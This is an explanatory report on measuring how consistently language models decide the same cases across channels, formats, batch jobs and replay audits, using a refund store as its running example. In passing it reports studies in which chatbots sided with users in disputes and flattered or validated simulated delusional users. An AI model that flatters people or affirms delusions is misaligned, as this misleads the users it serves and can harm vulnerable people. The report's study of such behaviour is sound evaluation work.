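| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 3.2% | 4.8% |

The sycophancy benchmark contributed the most to the average gap, which would be about 2.4 points without it. It uses pairs of posts about a personal dispute. The second post reverses the roles, so the writer is now in the wrong. A model fails a pair if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of pairs through the API and 44.2% through the website. A refund request is also one person's account of a dispute, so this result may be more relevant to the store than the scores on maths or science.

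Some gaps favored the website. GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher there than through the API on three benchmarks, including the one for social bias. On that benchmark, it beat GPT 5.4 Thinking on the website by 93.9% to 90.8% but trailed it through the API by 91.5% to 92.8%. The seven systems' API rankings only partly matched their website rankings, with an average correlation of 0.52. The match was generally worst where the systems had nearly equal scores, since a small shift could reorder them.

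The largest gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was on a test of choosing which of two options completes a sentence. It scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website, so at least 19% of its answers differed between the channels. Its repeat flip rates on this test were 4.1% through the API and 22.5% on the website, an average of 13.3%, so the excess flip rate was at least 5.7 points. The gap also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A fixed feature of the website should lower every run by a similar amount, so something that changed between runs, such as the account or the routing, may have contributed.

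Wang and colleagues misleadingly describe ChatGPT's gap as being as large as a downgrade from GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.3. They tested GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off, and it scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks.

### Copying the website's settings

If hidden instructions caused the gap, adding them to the API calls should remove it. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using copies of the providers' system prompts that had circulated publicly. This made the API about as inconsistent as the websites but did not close the gap in accuracy. According to the paper's text, the average size of the gap fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points, but calculating it from the paper's detailed results gives a rise from 3.8 to 4.2.

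The copied prompts changed behaviour, but often not in the way the website did. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 79.2% of pairs through the API and 68.1% on the website. The copied prompt raised its API score to 88.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 85.8% through the API and 66.8% on the website, and the copied prompt lowered its API score to 55.9%. The copies may have been incomplete or old, or the real prompts may work differently when combined with other components.

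Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. Wang and colleagues can't rule out that the websites ran different versions of the models. The paper is inconsistent about whether every question started a new chat, but a smaller test that did start new chats produced nearly the same scores for social bias.

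### Is moderation stricter on the web?

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how cautiously Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 responded to 100 sensitive statements through each channel. They collected one response to each statement per channel in October 2025, and several judges decided which response in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or hedged. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs a judge found one channel stricter.

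| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

GPT-4o's figures, 18% for web responses compared with 9% and 13% for API responses, count only the pairs in which it rated one response stricter than the other, although the paper's abstract presents them as moderation rates. It rated most pairs as equally moderated. Even if the two channels were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time.

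Claude Haiku's verdicts showed a much larger difference, but they matched the human verdicts on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. ChatGPT's web responses were about twice as long as its API responses, and Haiku may have counted the extra caveats as moderation. A classifier that labelled each response separately marked an average of 82% of web responses and 58% of API responses as moderated across the models. For Gemini, however, it marked more API responses (89%) than web responses (78%).

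The study collected one response per channel, so it has no baseline for how much responses ordinarily vary within a channel. The inputs also differed slightly, because a sentence telling the model to respond as an expert was the system prompt in the API but part of the user's message on the web.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports a clearer case of a refusal that depended on the channel. The researchers asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim extended accepted ideas about kinship in evolution to ethnic groups and migration in a way that mainstream biologists reject. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but scored the claim 25 in all 20 runs through the API.

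### Gaps in both directions

Scarso and colleagues repeated their test four times between October 2025 and February 2026. These are average scores from the last round:

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |

A program that treated Grok 4.1 Fast's scores above 50 as credible would accept the claim through the API and reject it on the website. However, the website's low average looks more like a malfunction than a considered rating, because the website returned a bare 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two.

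In both channels, all models gave a basic fact about evolution an average rating of 95 or above and a long-refuted theory 5 or below. The channel therefore mattered only for the contested claim, just as a change of format matters most for close refund cases.

Part of the gap may come from the temperature setting, which was 0 for the API calls and left at each website's default. Gemini 3 Pro always gave a score of 15 through the API, but between 15 and 60 on the website. If 15 was just its most likely score, sampling alone could have raised the website average.

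Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also found gaps in both directions between the website and the API. They had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants scored each reply. ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API, where harmful behaviour such as flattery or treating a delusion as true was nearly twice as intense as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. OpenAI provides these API models specifically so that outsiders can evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour.

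Only the first message was the same in both channels, because the simulated user responded to what the chatbot wrote. A small early difference could therefore grow over 20 turns. Each scenario ran only once per model and channel, so the study can't separate the channel's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

Pu and colleagues handled that problem better by sending each patient question three times through each channel and comparing the differences between channels with the differences between repeats. The medical content varied only slightly more between channels than between repeats within a channel. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in the conditions, tests and other medical concepts GPT-5.3 mentioned was 0.615 between ChatGPT and the API and 0.653 between repeats. The levels of care mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency visit, also overlapped nearly as much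 between channels as between repeats.

Style differed far more, and the direction of the difference depended on the model version. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of replies on the website and 54% through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. A store that tested its refund process with one version might find that the next version asks for receipts more often in the other channel.

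### Why outsiders can't find the cause

All these audits compare one whole product with another, so they can detect a difference but not determine whether a system prompt, a router or a filter caused it. An unannounced update can also look like a difference between channels if it happens between two tests or affects only one channel.

Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4 on the website gave scores from 10 to 92 in the first round. About two weeks later, it gave 70 to 75 every time, while the API average stayed at 24.8. The researchers connect this change to reports that Grok's system prompts had changed. But the API version of another model, Grok 4 Fast, gave exactly 70 in every run later that month, so the website may have switched models instead, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

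The behaviour of a model accessed through an API can also change over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with an August test of the same API model. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed.

Intermediaries are another possible cause of differences. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after its scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly.

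### Adding one component at a time

Someone inside the company could find the cause by building the chatbot up from the bare model:

1. Fix one exact model version, and run the test requests with no system prompt, tools or memory.
2. Add the chatbot's system prompt and run the same requests again.
3. Add the default settings, tools, memory, router and filters, one at a time, with a new run after each.
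4. Compare the finished set-up with the live product. If their decisions still differ by more than repeated runs do, a component is missing.

Each set-up must be run at least twice to measure its repeat flip rate. Output filters are an exception, since the insider can save each reply before and after filtering and compare the two without running the model again.

The order in which the insider adds components can affect which one appears responsible for changed decisions. Suppose the system prompt instructs the model to check the log of playing time, and a tool gives it access to the log. Neither changes any decisions alone, but together they change 8 in 100. All 8 changes appear when the insider adds the second component, whether that is the prompt or the tool.

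To catch this, the insider can also start from the complete chatbot and remove one component at a time. Removing either the prompt or the tool would change the same 8 decisions. Testing every combination of six components would take 64 set-ups, while testing each component alone and the chatbot without each component takes 14, including the bare model and the complete chatbot.

A store that runs its own refund assistant writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and decides what the assistant remembers, so it can switch each of these on and off. It can't see the provider's filters or the exact hardware. But if its chat assistant and form service call the same API model, the store controls many of the likely causes of a difference between their decisions.

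### Batch jobs compared with live calls

A batch job doesn't go through a chat website, so it should resemble a live API call more closely than a chatbot does. According to OpenAI, each line of a batch file takes the same parameters as a live call to the same endpoint. That statement covers the settings a developer sends, but not how OpenAI schedules, routes or filters the requests.

Batch services can restrict the choice of model. OpenRouter applies one model to every request in a batch, so a store that sends close cases to a larger model would need a separate batch for them. An early preview of Microsoft's service supported only listed model versions and could process requests at any Azure OpenAI location, according to *Getting started with Azure OpenAI global batch deployments (preview)*.

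Settings that work in live calls also need checking in batch jobs. The Google option mentioned in the first section forced answers into a fixed structure in every direct call but in none of the batch calls. A store that relied on it could get answers from its overnight job that its program can't read.

The provider may also run the model differently for batch jobs. *BatchGen* (2026) explains that batch systems aim to finish the whole job as soon as possible, while live services aim to respond quickly to each user. This can change how many requests the hardware processes together, which can affect how it rounds numbers. A job may also run hours after the store submits it, so an update may happen before it runs.

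Cancelled jobs can create a different kind of inconsistency. OpenAI returns whatever results are complete, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. If the store then resubmits the whole file, some customers will have two decisions, which may not match.

No published study seems to have compared decisions from batch jobs with decisions from live calls. The closest evidence concerns whether programs can read the answers. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) sent 7,605 text classification requests to each of two models through batch services. All of GPT-5.5's answers were readable, as were all but one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's after retries. This is reassuring about reliability, but the labels could still differ from those of live calls.

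Researchers sometimes mix live calls and batch jobs without testing whether the two are equivalent. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) compares two ways of showing tissue images to GPT-5. Its first experiment used live calls for one method and batch jobs for the other, so any difference between live calls and batch jobs would look like a difference between the methods. The second experiment avoided this problem by using batch jobs for everything.

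A store could run the missing comparison at little cost by sending the same few hundred refund requests twice as live calls and twice as batch jobs, with identical prompts and settings. If the provider offers an exact model version, the store can specify it so that both channels run the same model.

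## How to analyse the results of paired requests

Suppose the refund store prepares 1,000 test requests and sends each one four times, twice as prose and twice as labelled fields. The decisions differ between the two prose runs for 3% of requests, between the two field runs for 5%, and between a prose run and a field run for 9%, averaged over the four possible pairings. The repeat flip rates average 4%, so the excess flip rate is 5 percentage points. The store needs other calculations to find out whether requests in one format get more generous decisions and which customers are affected.

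### What the excess measures

Let *p* be the probability that the model approves a particular request when it arrives as prose, and *q* the probability when it arrives as fields. If the runs are independent:

- Two prose runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), a formula that Xie and Alanwar also use for two random batches.
- Two field runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- A prose run and a field run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

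The two repeat rates average *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the rate between formats leaves

*p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)²

The excess flip rate for the whole test is the average of (*p* − *q*)² over all requests. Squares are never negative, so a request that does better as prose can't cancel out one that does better as fields.

The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so the root-mean-square gap between *p* and *q* is about 22 percentage points. This average gives extra weight to large gaps, and most requests here must have a much smaller one. If the model never approved a request as prose but approved it 22% of the time as fields, two field runs would disagree about a third of the time, far more than the 5% the store measured. A small group of requests with large gaps fits the results better. Fifty complete reversals would produce an excess of 5 points, as would about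 78 requests that the model always approves as prose and approves a fifth of the time as fields.

With two runs per format, the store can calculate the excess by sorting its requests into four groups:

| Result of the four runs | Requests | Each adds to the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision every time | 875 | 0 |
| One format split, the other consistent | 60 | 0 |
| Both formats split | 10 | −½ |
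| Both formats consistent, with opposite decisions | 55 | 1 |

The total is 55 − 5 = 50, or 5% of 1,000. The negative entries correct for requests that fall in the last row by chance. If the format has no effect, random variation can make the excess slightly negative. A clearly negative excess suggests that something else changed between the runs.

The calculation needs the repeat rates of both formats. Subtracting only the prose rate would give 6 points, and subtracting only the field rate would give 4. The calculation also assumes that repeats are independent. If the server reuses cached results for repeats, they agree too often and the excess looks too large.

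### Which format gets more approvals

The next table compares one prose run with one field run. They disagree on 90 requests.

| | Approved as fields | Denied as fields |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as prose | 535 | 65 |
| Denied as prose | 25 | 375 |

The model approved 600 requests as prose and 560 as fields, a net shift of 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether such a shift could easily be chance. It ignores the 910 requests with matching decisions and asks whether the other 90 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

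(65 − 25)² / (65 + 25) = 17.8

If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value this large would occur about once in 40,000 tests, so prose almost certainly gets more approvals. The test needs no repeat baseline, because ordinary variation between runs produces flips equally often in both directions.

McNemar's test detects whether decisions flip more often in one direction than the other, so it can't show that a model treats individual requests consistently. If the 90 flips had split into 45 and 45, the statistic would be zero, even though 90 customers would have received different decisions in the two runs and ordinary variation would account for only about 40 of them.

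Balanced flips like these are common when engineers change how a model runs. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested settings that reduce the computing resources a small model needs, including one that stores intermediate results as 8-bit numbers. On 3,380 questions, this setting flipped 3.36% of answers between right and wrong, about twice as many as reordering the requests did. Compared with one ordinary run, it corrected 63 answers and spoiled 61. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.93, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 93% of the time. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compressed a decision model to about 4 bits per weight and tested it on 31,275 questions. The number of correct answers changed by six, even though 436 decisions got worse.

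When there are few flips, the version of McNemar's test also matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed an airway problem and one recovered from it. The simple formula gives a p-value of 0.034, but an exact calculation gives 0.070, which is above the usual 0.05 limit. A compromise called the mid-p version gives 0.039. Fagerland and his co-authors recommend the mid-p version because, in calculations for 9,595 scenarios, it never exceeded the intended rate of false alarms, while the exact version was too cautious.

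### Agreement beyond chance

Two formats would agree on many requests even if their decisions were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the observed agreement is 91%. If the system approved requests at random, at rates of 60% in one format and 56% in the other, its decisions would agree on 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 51.2% of them, so kappa is 0.82. The repeated runs again provide a baseline: with the same approval rates, kappa would be 0.94 between two prose runs and 0.90 between two field runs.

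Kappa depends heavily on how often the model approves. If a more generous store's model approved 960 requests as prose and 920 as fields, with the same 65 and 25 flips, the flip rate would still be 9%, but kappa would fall to 0.21. The low value points to a real problem, because the model's denials rarely match across formats. Of the 105 requests it denied in at least one format, it denied only 15 in both. The store should therefore report kappa with the approval rates and the flip rate, since none of the three can replace the others.

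Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more sets of decisions, corrected for chance. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses it to measure how well three repeated runs agree on the labels of 428 software issue reports.

### Three or more formats

Suppose the store also sends the 1,000 requests as table rows, and the model approves 590 of them. Cochran's Q tests whether the approval rates of several formats differ by more than chance. For *k* formats,

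*Q* = *k*(*k* − 1) × Σ(*A*ⱼ − *Ā*)² / Σ*r*ᵢ(*k* − *r*ᵢ)

Here *A*ⱼ is the number of approvals in format *j*, *Ā* is the mean of *A*ⱼ across formats, and *r*ᵢ is the number of formats in which the model approved request *i*. A request that gets the same decision in every format adds nothing to the denominator.

If each pair of the three formats disagrees on 90 requests, 135 requests have mixed decisions. Each adds 2 to the denominator, which comes to 270. With approvals of 600, 560 and 590, *Q* is 19.3, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 15,000 tests. With two formats, the formula reduces to McNemar's, and like McNemar's test, it can't detect flips that balance out. A significant *Q* also doesn't identify which formats differ, so Zhang and colleagues followed it with McNemar tests on pairs of file types.

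The 135 mixed requests are 13.5% of the total, although any two formats disagree on only 9%. The share of requests on which at least one format disagrees rises with the number of formats, even if format has no effect at all. If the model approves a request with probability *p* in every format, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a request has a 90% chance of approval each time it is submitted, whatever the format, the chance that the decisions will not all match is 18% with two formats, 34% with four and 47% with six. A fair baseline for four formats is therefore four repeats of one format. Otherwise, a vendor that tests six formats will look worse than one that tests two.

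### Why equal accuracy proves little

Suppose experienced clerks label all 1,000 requests, and the model turns out to be wrong on 20% of them in each format. The store might conclude that the formats are interchangeable. But when two yes-or-no decisions differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so Xie and Alanwar show that

flip rate = *e*A + *e*B − 2*e*AB

where *e*A and *e*B are the two error rates and *e*AB is the share of requests that both formats get wrong. If the errors fall on the same requests, the flip rate is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0%. If they never overlap, it is 40%. Equal accuracy is compatible with anything in between. The flip rate of 9% in the example means that 15.5% of requests are wrong in both formats, another 4.5% only as prose and another 4.5% only as fields.

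With three or more possible decisions, the formula gives only the lowest possible flip rate, because the decisions in both formats can be wrong and still differ. The upper limit in this example is still 40%, since at least one decision is wrong whenever the two differ.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The typical share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical difference in accuracy.

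### When the model returns probabilities

Some models return a probability for each possible decision, which shows changes that are too small to flip anything. Total variation distance summarises the difference between two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ|*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

| Decision | Prose | Fields | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
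| Deny | 35% | 38% | 3 points |
| Ask for a receipt | 15% | 20% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 16 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.08. This is also the largest gap for any outcome or group of outcomes, which here is the gap for approval. Feng used a limit of 0.05 when testing whether models keep questions apart, so this request would have failed under that limit.

If the only decisions are approve and deny, the distance is the gap between *p* and *q*. For a model that picks its decision at random according to these probabilities, the excess flip rate is the average of the squared distances, and the store could estimate it from one run per format. One run per format is not enough if the model reasons before it decides, because the probability it returns applies only to the reasoning it has just written, and the model might reason differently in another run.

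If the system always takes the most probable decision, the decision can stay the same when the distance between probabilities is large and flip when it is small. A drop in the probability of approval from 90% to 70% changes nothing for the customer, while a drop from 51% to 49% reverses the decision. Blagojevich and Sunderland report both the flip rate and the average distance for this kind of system.

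### How many requests a test needs

Finding no flips in a small test is weak evidence of consistency. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a store that finds none in 300 pairs can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but can't rule out 0.5%. When a test finds no flips, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of pairs, at 95% confidence. Rane found no changed texts in 3,380 questions for several settings when the server used batch-invariant kernels, which still allows a rate of up to 0.09%.

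Measuring an excess takes more requests than people usually expect. With the 1,000 requests in the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 6.5 points. With 100 requests and the same proportions, it would run from 0.4 to 9.6 points, which is too wide to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one.

Running each request several times helps, as does adding more requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise in repeated answers to the same question and noise due to the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for a conventional statistical test to detect the difference. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging removes only the noise in repeated answers, so a thousand runs of 20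 refund requests would show precisely how the model treats those 20 but leave uncertainty about how it treats others.

Each format needs at least two runs, which provide only one repeat comparison. Rane restarted an unchanged system three times and found that pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 questions. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the baseline, an automatic check rejected the third run, even though the system hadn't changed. Rane recommends at least three runs for the baseline.

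All these calculations also assume that the requests are independent. If the store writes 300 requests by rewording 30 canonical records ten times each, and the rewordings of a record all give the same result, it has only 30 independent observations. If it saw no flips, it could then rule out only flip rates above about 10%. Pooling runs creates the same problem, because adding up all four pairings of prose and field runs could give 360 flips and a McNemar statistic of 71 without the store having tested any more customers.

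The bootstrap handles both problems. The store draws records at random from its test set, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. It keeps each record's requests and runs together and recalculates the excess. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If several requests come from one customer, the store can draw customers instead of records.

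### Setting the margin before the test

To show that two formats are equivalent, a store has to choose a margin, the largest difference it would accept, and show that the real difference is smaller. The standard method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. A non-significant McNemar test doesn't show equivalence, because the result will always be non-significant if the sample is small enough.

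With 45 flips each way, the interval for the net shift in approvals is −1.6 to +1.6 percentage points. This result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1, so the store must choose the margin before it sees the results. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) made 15 comparisons between versions of an AI maths tutor and found 3 equivalent with a margin of 5 points and all 15 with a margin of 10. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

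The number of requests needed depends on the flip rate *f* and the margin *m*. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, the store needs about

*n* = (1.64 + 1.28)² × *f* / *m*²

With a flip rate of 9%, this is about 1,930 requests for a margin of 2 points and 7,700 for a margin of 1 point. Singh's formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives smaller samples. But an estimate can be either too high or too low to pass, so those samples give only about a 60% chance of passing.

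A margin for approvals still allows any number of flips that cancel out, so the excess flip rate needs its own margin. Rane's check uses a margin of 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 points for excess flips. A system passes on flips if its excess is clearly below 0.5 points and fails if it is clearly above. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The 8-bit setting passed on accuracy and failed on flips. If the refund store had allowed an excess of 2 points, its result of 3.5 to 6.5 points would be a clear failure.

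### Sending order and unreadable replies

The store should put all 4,000 calls in one random order, so that a busy hour or an unannounced update affects both formats and their repeats alike. In Rane's results, restarting the unchanged system with the questions in the same order flipped 1.38% of outcomes, while shuffling the questions flipped 1.72%. Compared with the restarts, three harmless settings seemed to cause extra flips, but so did shuffling alone. A baseline whose runs all use the same order therefore understates ordinary variation and makes it look like an effect of the format.

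Replies that a program can't read should have their own row in the results. Suppose 30 of the field replies were unreadable, and 90 of the other 970 requests flipped. The flip rate for all 1,000 is then between 9% and 12%, depending on what the unreadable replies would have decided. Dropping the 30 gives 9.3% and hides this uncertainty. Counting them as denials may be right if the live system does the same, but the store should then report how many flips come from parsing. Parsing can have a large effect. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the rule for extracting answers from the same model output raised measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

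### Which requests and customers are affected

An average can hide opposite shifts in different groups. In an early experiment by Xie and Alanwar, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments about race as harmful when it judged them alone and 35% when it judged them in batches. GLM-4 moved the other way, from 49% to 55%, although its overall rate stayed at 50%. The refund store, for example, could check customers who write in a second language, since a form may help them more than others. It should report each group's approval rates as well as its flip rate, because only the approval rates show which groups gain.

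Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If format has no effect and the store runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Holm's correction keeps this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* repeated its audit of demographic bias with the questions shuffled, which changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but no category differed significantly between the runs after Holm's correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and suits a first search through many groups, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

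Flips also need to be reported by distance from the threshold. These figures divide the 1,000 refund requests by playing time, with the policy's limit at 2 hours:

| Playing time | Requests | Average repeat flip rate | Flip rate between formats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
| 1 to 3 hours | 200 | 14.5% | 35.0% | 20.5 points |
| Over 3 hours | 300 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.3 points |

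The overall excess of 5 points does not describe any of these groups well. For the customer with three hours of play, the effect of the format is about four times the average.

Similarly, in Rane's results, 70% of the flips caused by the harmless settings occurred in the tenth of questions where the model's leading tokens were closest to a tie. Answer length predicted flips almost as well, though, so some of this pattern may arise because long answers have more chances to go wrong. For the refund store, grouping requests by playing time is better than grouping them by the model's own score, because a change of format can move a request from one score band to another.

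The store can also use the breakdown to correct for a test set that doesn't match its real requests, since testers often include extra close cases, which raise the flip rate. If 60% of real customers have played for less than 1 hour, 5% for 1 to 3 hours and 35% for more than 3 hours, the expected excess among real requests is 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 20.5 + 0.35 × 2.3, or about 2 points.

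## How to re-run logged requests as an audit

The refund store can also re-run real customer requests from its log, which are less tidy than test pairs built from templates. It runs each request again, both unchanged and in another format, and compares the decisions. This is a replay audit, although the term has no standard definition and people use "replay" for procedures that test quite different things.

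### Three procedures called replay

- Playback puts recorded model answers back through the store's code without calling a model. It tests whether the code still builds the same prompts and reads the same decisions from the same answers.
- An unchanged re-run sends a logged request to the live model again. It tests whether the system still makes the same decision.
- A converted re-run sends the logged request in another format. Comparing it with unchanged re-runs tests whether the format affects the decision.

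*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes agent software that can play back a logged run exactly. The software stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request. If the code builds a request with the same hash during playback, it gets the stored response. In strict mode, playback stops at the first event that differs from the log. One example run has 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it from recorded responses gives the same log, byte for byte. Because playback never runs the model, the logs would match however inconsistent the model was.

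Playback is therefore a good test of code. If the store changes the program that reads decisions from answers, it can run last month's stored answers through both the old and new versions, and any difference in the decisions must come from the program. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), an experiment with simulated personas, published its records so that anyone can check 4,916 runs without calling a model.

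Developers also use similar names for different procedures. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a "mock" replay gives recorded tool results to a new model. In the software described next, a "mocked" replay uses recorded model responses, so no model runs. An auditor who hears that a system passed a mock replay has to ask whether the tool results or the model responses were recorded.

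### What NovaFabric's replay modes can guarantee

NovaFabric is open-source software that records AI agent runs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, September 2026) describes four replay modes. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October report on a newer release, the four modes keep their names, but three of them work differently, and there is a fifth mode.

| Mode | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Shows the log and runs nothing | The same |
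| Mocked | Re-runs the program with recorded model responses but live tools | Re-runs it with recorded model responses and tool results, and stops if anything differs |
| Exact | Re-runs everything with the same model, data and environment | Runs nothing, and checks whether the log has a fixed environment and a seed for every model call |
| Semantic | Re-runs with a model that may differ, and compares meanings | Runs nothing, and scores recorded responses by text similarity |
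| Intervention | Not included | Re-runs the program with a chosen change (experimental) |

In September, the exact mode guaranteed identical output only if the original run was deterministic, and hosted models are rarely deterministic. The October report goes further and treats re-running a hosted model's prompt a month later as a new experiment, because providers change their models. None of the modes converts a request to another format. A store that used the October release would have to build both kinds of live re-run itself.

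The September paper also tested the mocked mode on ten recorded workloads. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight stalled on network connections because that release sent tool calls to the live environment. The October release can use recorded results for many tools, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with it.

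### What the log has to hold

A re-run is only as good as the record it starts from. For the refund store, each log entry needs the following:

| What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The raw message or file, before parsing | The audit can't detect a parsing fault |
| The versions of the parser and serialization rules, with the record they produced | A re-run may use newer rules without anyone noticing |
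| The full prompt, including the system prompt | Nobody can check whether two runs gave the model the same text |
| The exact model version and the settings sent to it | A changed setting looks like a changed decision |
| The other records in the prompt, in order | The re-run gives the request different neighbours |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | The re-run looks up today's facts instead of the original ones |
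| The raw answer, any score and threshold, and the decision | The audit can't separate the model's choice from the program's reading of it |
| The channel, the time and an ID that links all of these | The auditor has the files but can't put them together |

The links between logged files matter as much as the files themselves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which describes a system for developing trading strategies, gave a language model three versions of 44 run records and asked it to find specific evidence. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence and could replay all 44 runs. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final outputs, and it could not replay any runs in either case. The model had the same limited number of lookups each time, so a patient human might do better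 with the unorganised files.

A log that holds only hashes can't support a re-run, because nobody can rebuild a request from its hash. Some systems log only hashes to avoid storing personal data, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety analysis tool that does this by default. Hashes are still enough to check that two runs received the same text. *ReplayLens* (2026) used them to match 2,160 batches of prompts from two runs before comparing the outputs.

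Logging can also fail without raising an error. In an early build of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every run, although recording seemed to work. In a later test, a server confirmed 41,774 uploads without writing any of them to its database. The store can catch such gaps by comparing the number of logged decisions with a separate count, such as the number of refunds and rejections in its payment system.

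### Unreadable answers logged as decisions

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 logged runs of agents on two invented financial tasks with 50 cases each. In one, the agent escalates, dismisses or investigates a suspicious transaction. In the other, it fixes, escalates or quarantines a faulty data record. Each case ran three or eight times, depending on the model, and Khatchadourian measured how often all the runs of a case agreed.

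Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same logged decision in all three runs for 84% of the data records but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%, so comparing only decisions can miss an agent that consults different information each time. Comparing only tool names can miss a changed decision, as it would have in three transaction cases where GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but the logged decision changed.

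The logged decisions also may not all be the model's own. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it recorded "investigate" for a transaction or "quarantine" for a data record. These defaults look the same in the logs as decisions the model made, so a model that never gave a readable answer would appear perfectly consistent. For a record with a negative trade price, all three of Sonnet's logged decisions were "quarantine", although it called a tool to escalate the case to a human in only one run. Those logged decisions could be Sonnet's own or the program's defaults.

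The logs also recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the program never sent them a temperature. When decisions changed between runs, the program rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool results, so the evidence is missing in the cases an auditor would most want to examine.

A refund system that silently denies a request after an unreadable answer would create the same problem. Its log should record both the unreadable answer and the denial.

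### Running the audit

With a complete log, the store can run the audit in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of logged requests from each channel.
2. Run each request again unchanged, at least twice.
3. Convert each request to another format and run that version at least twice.
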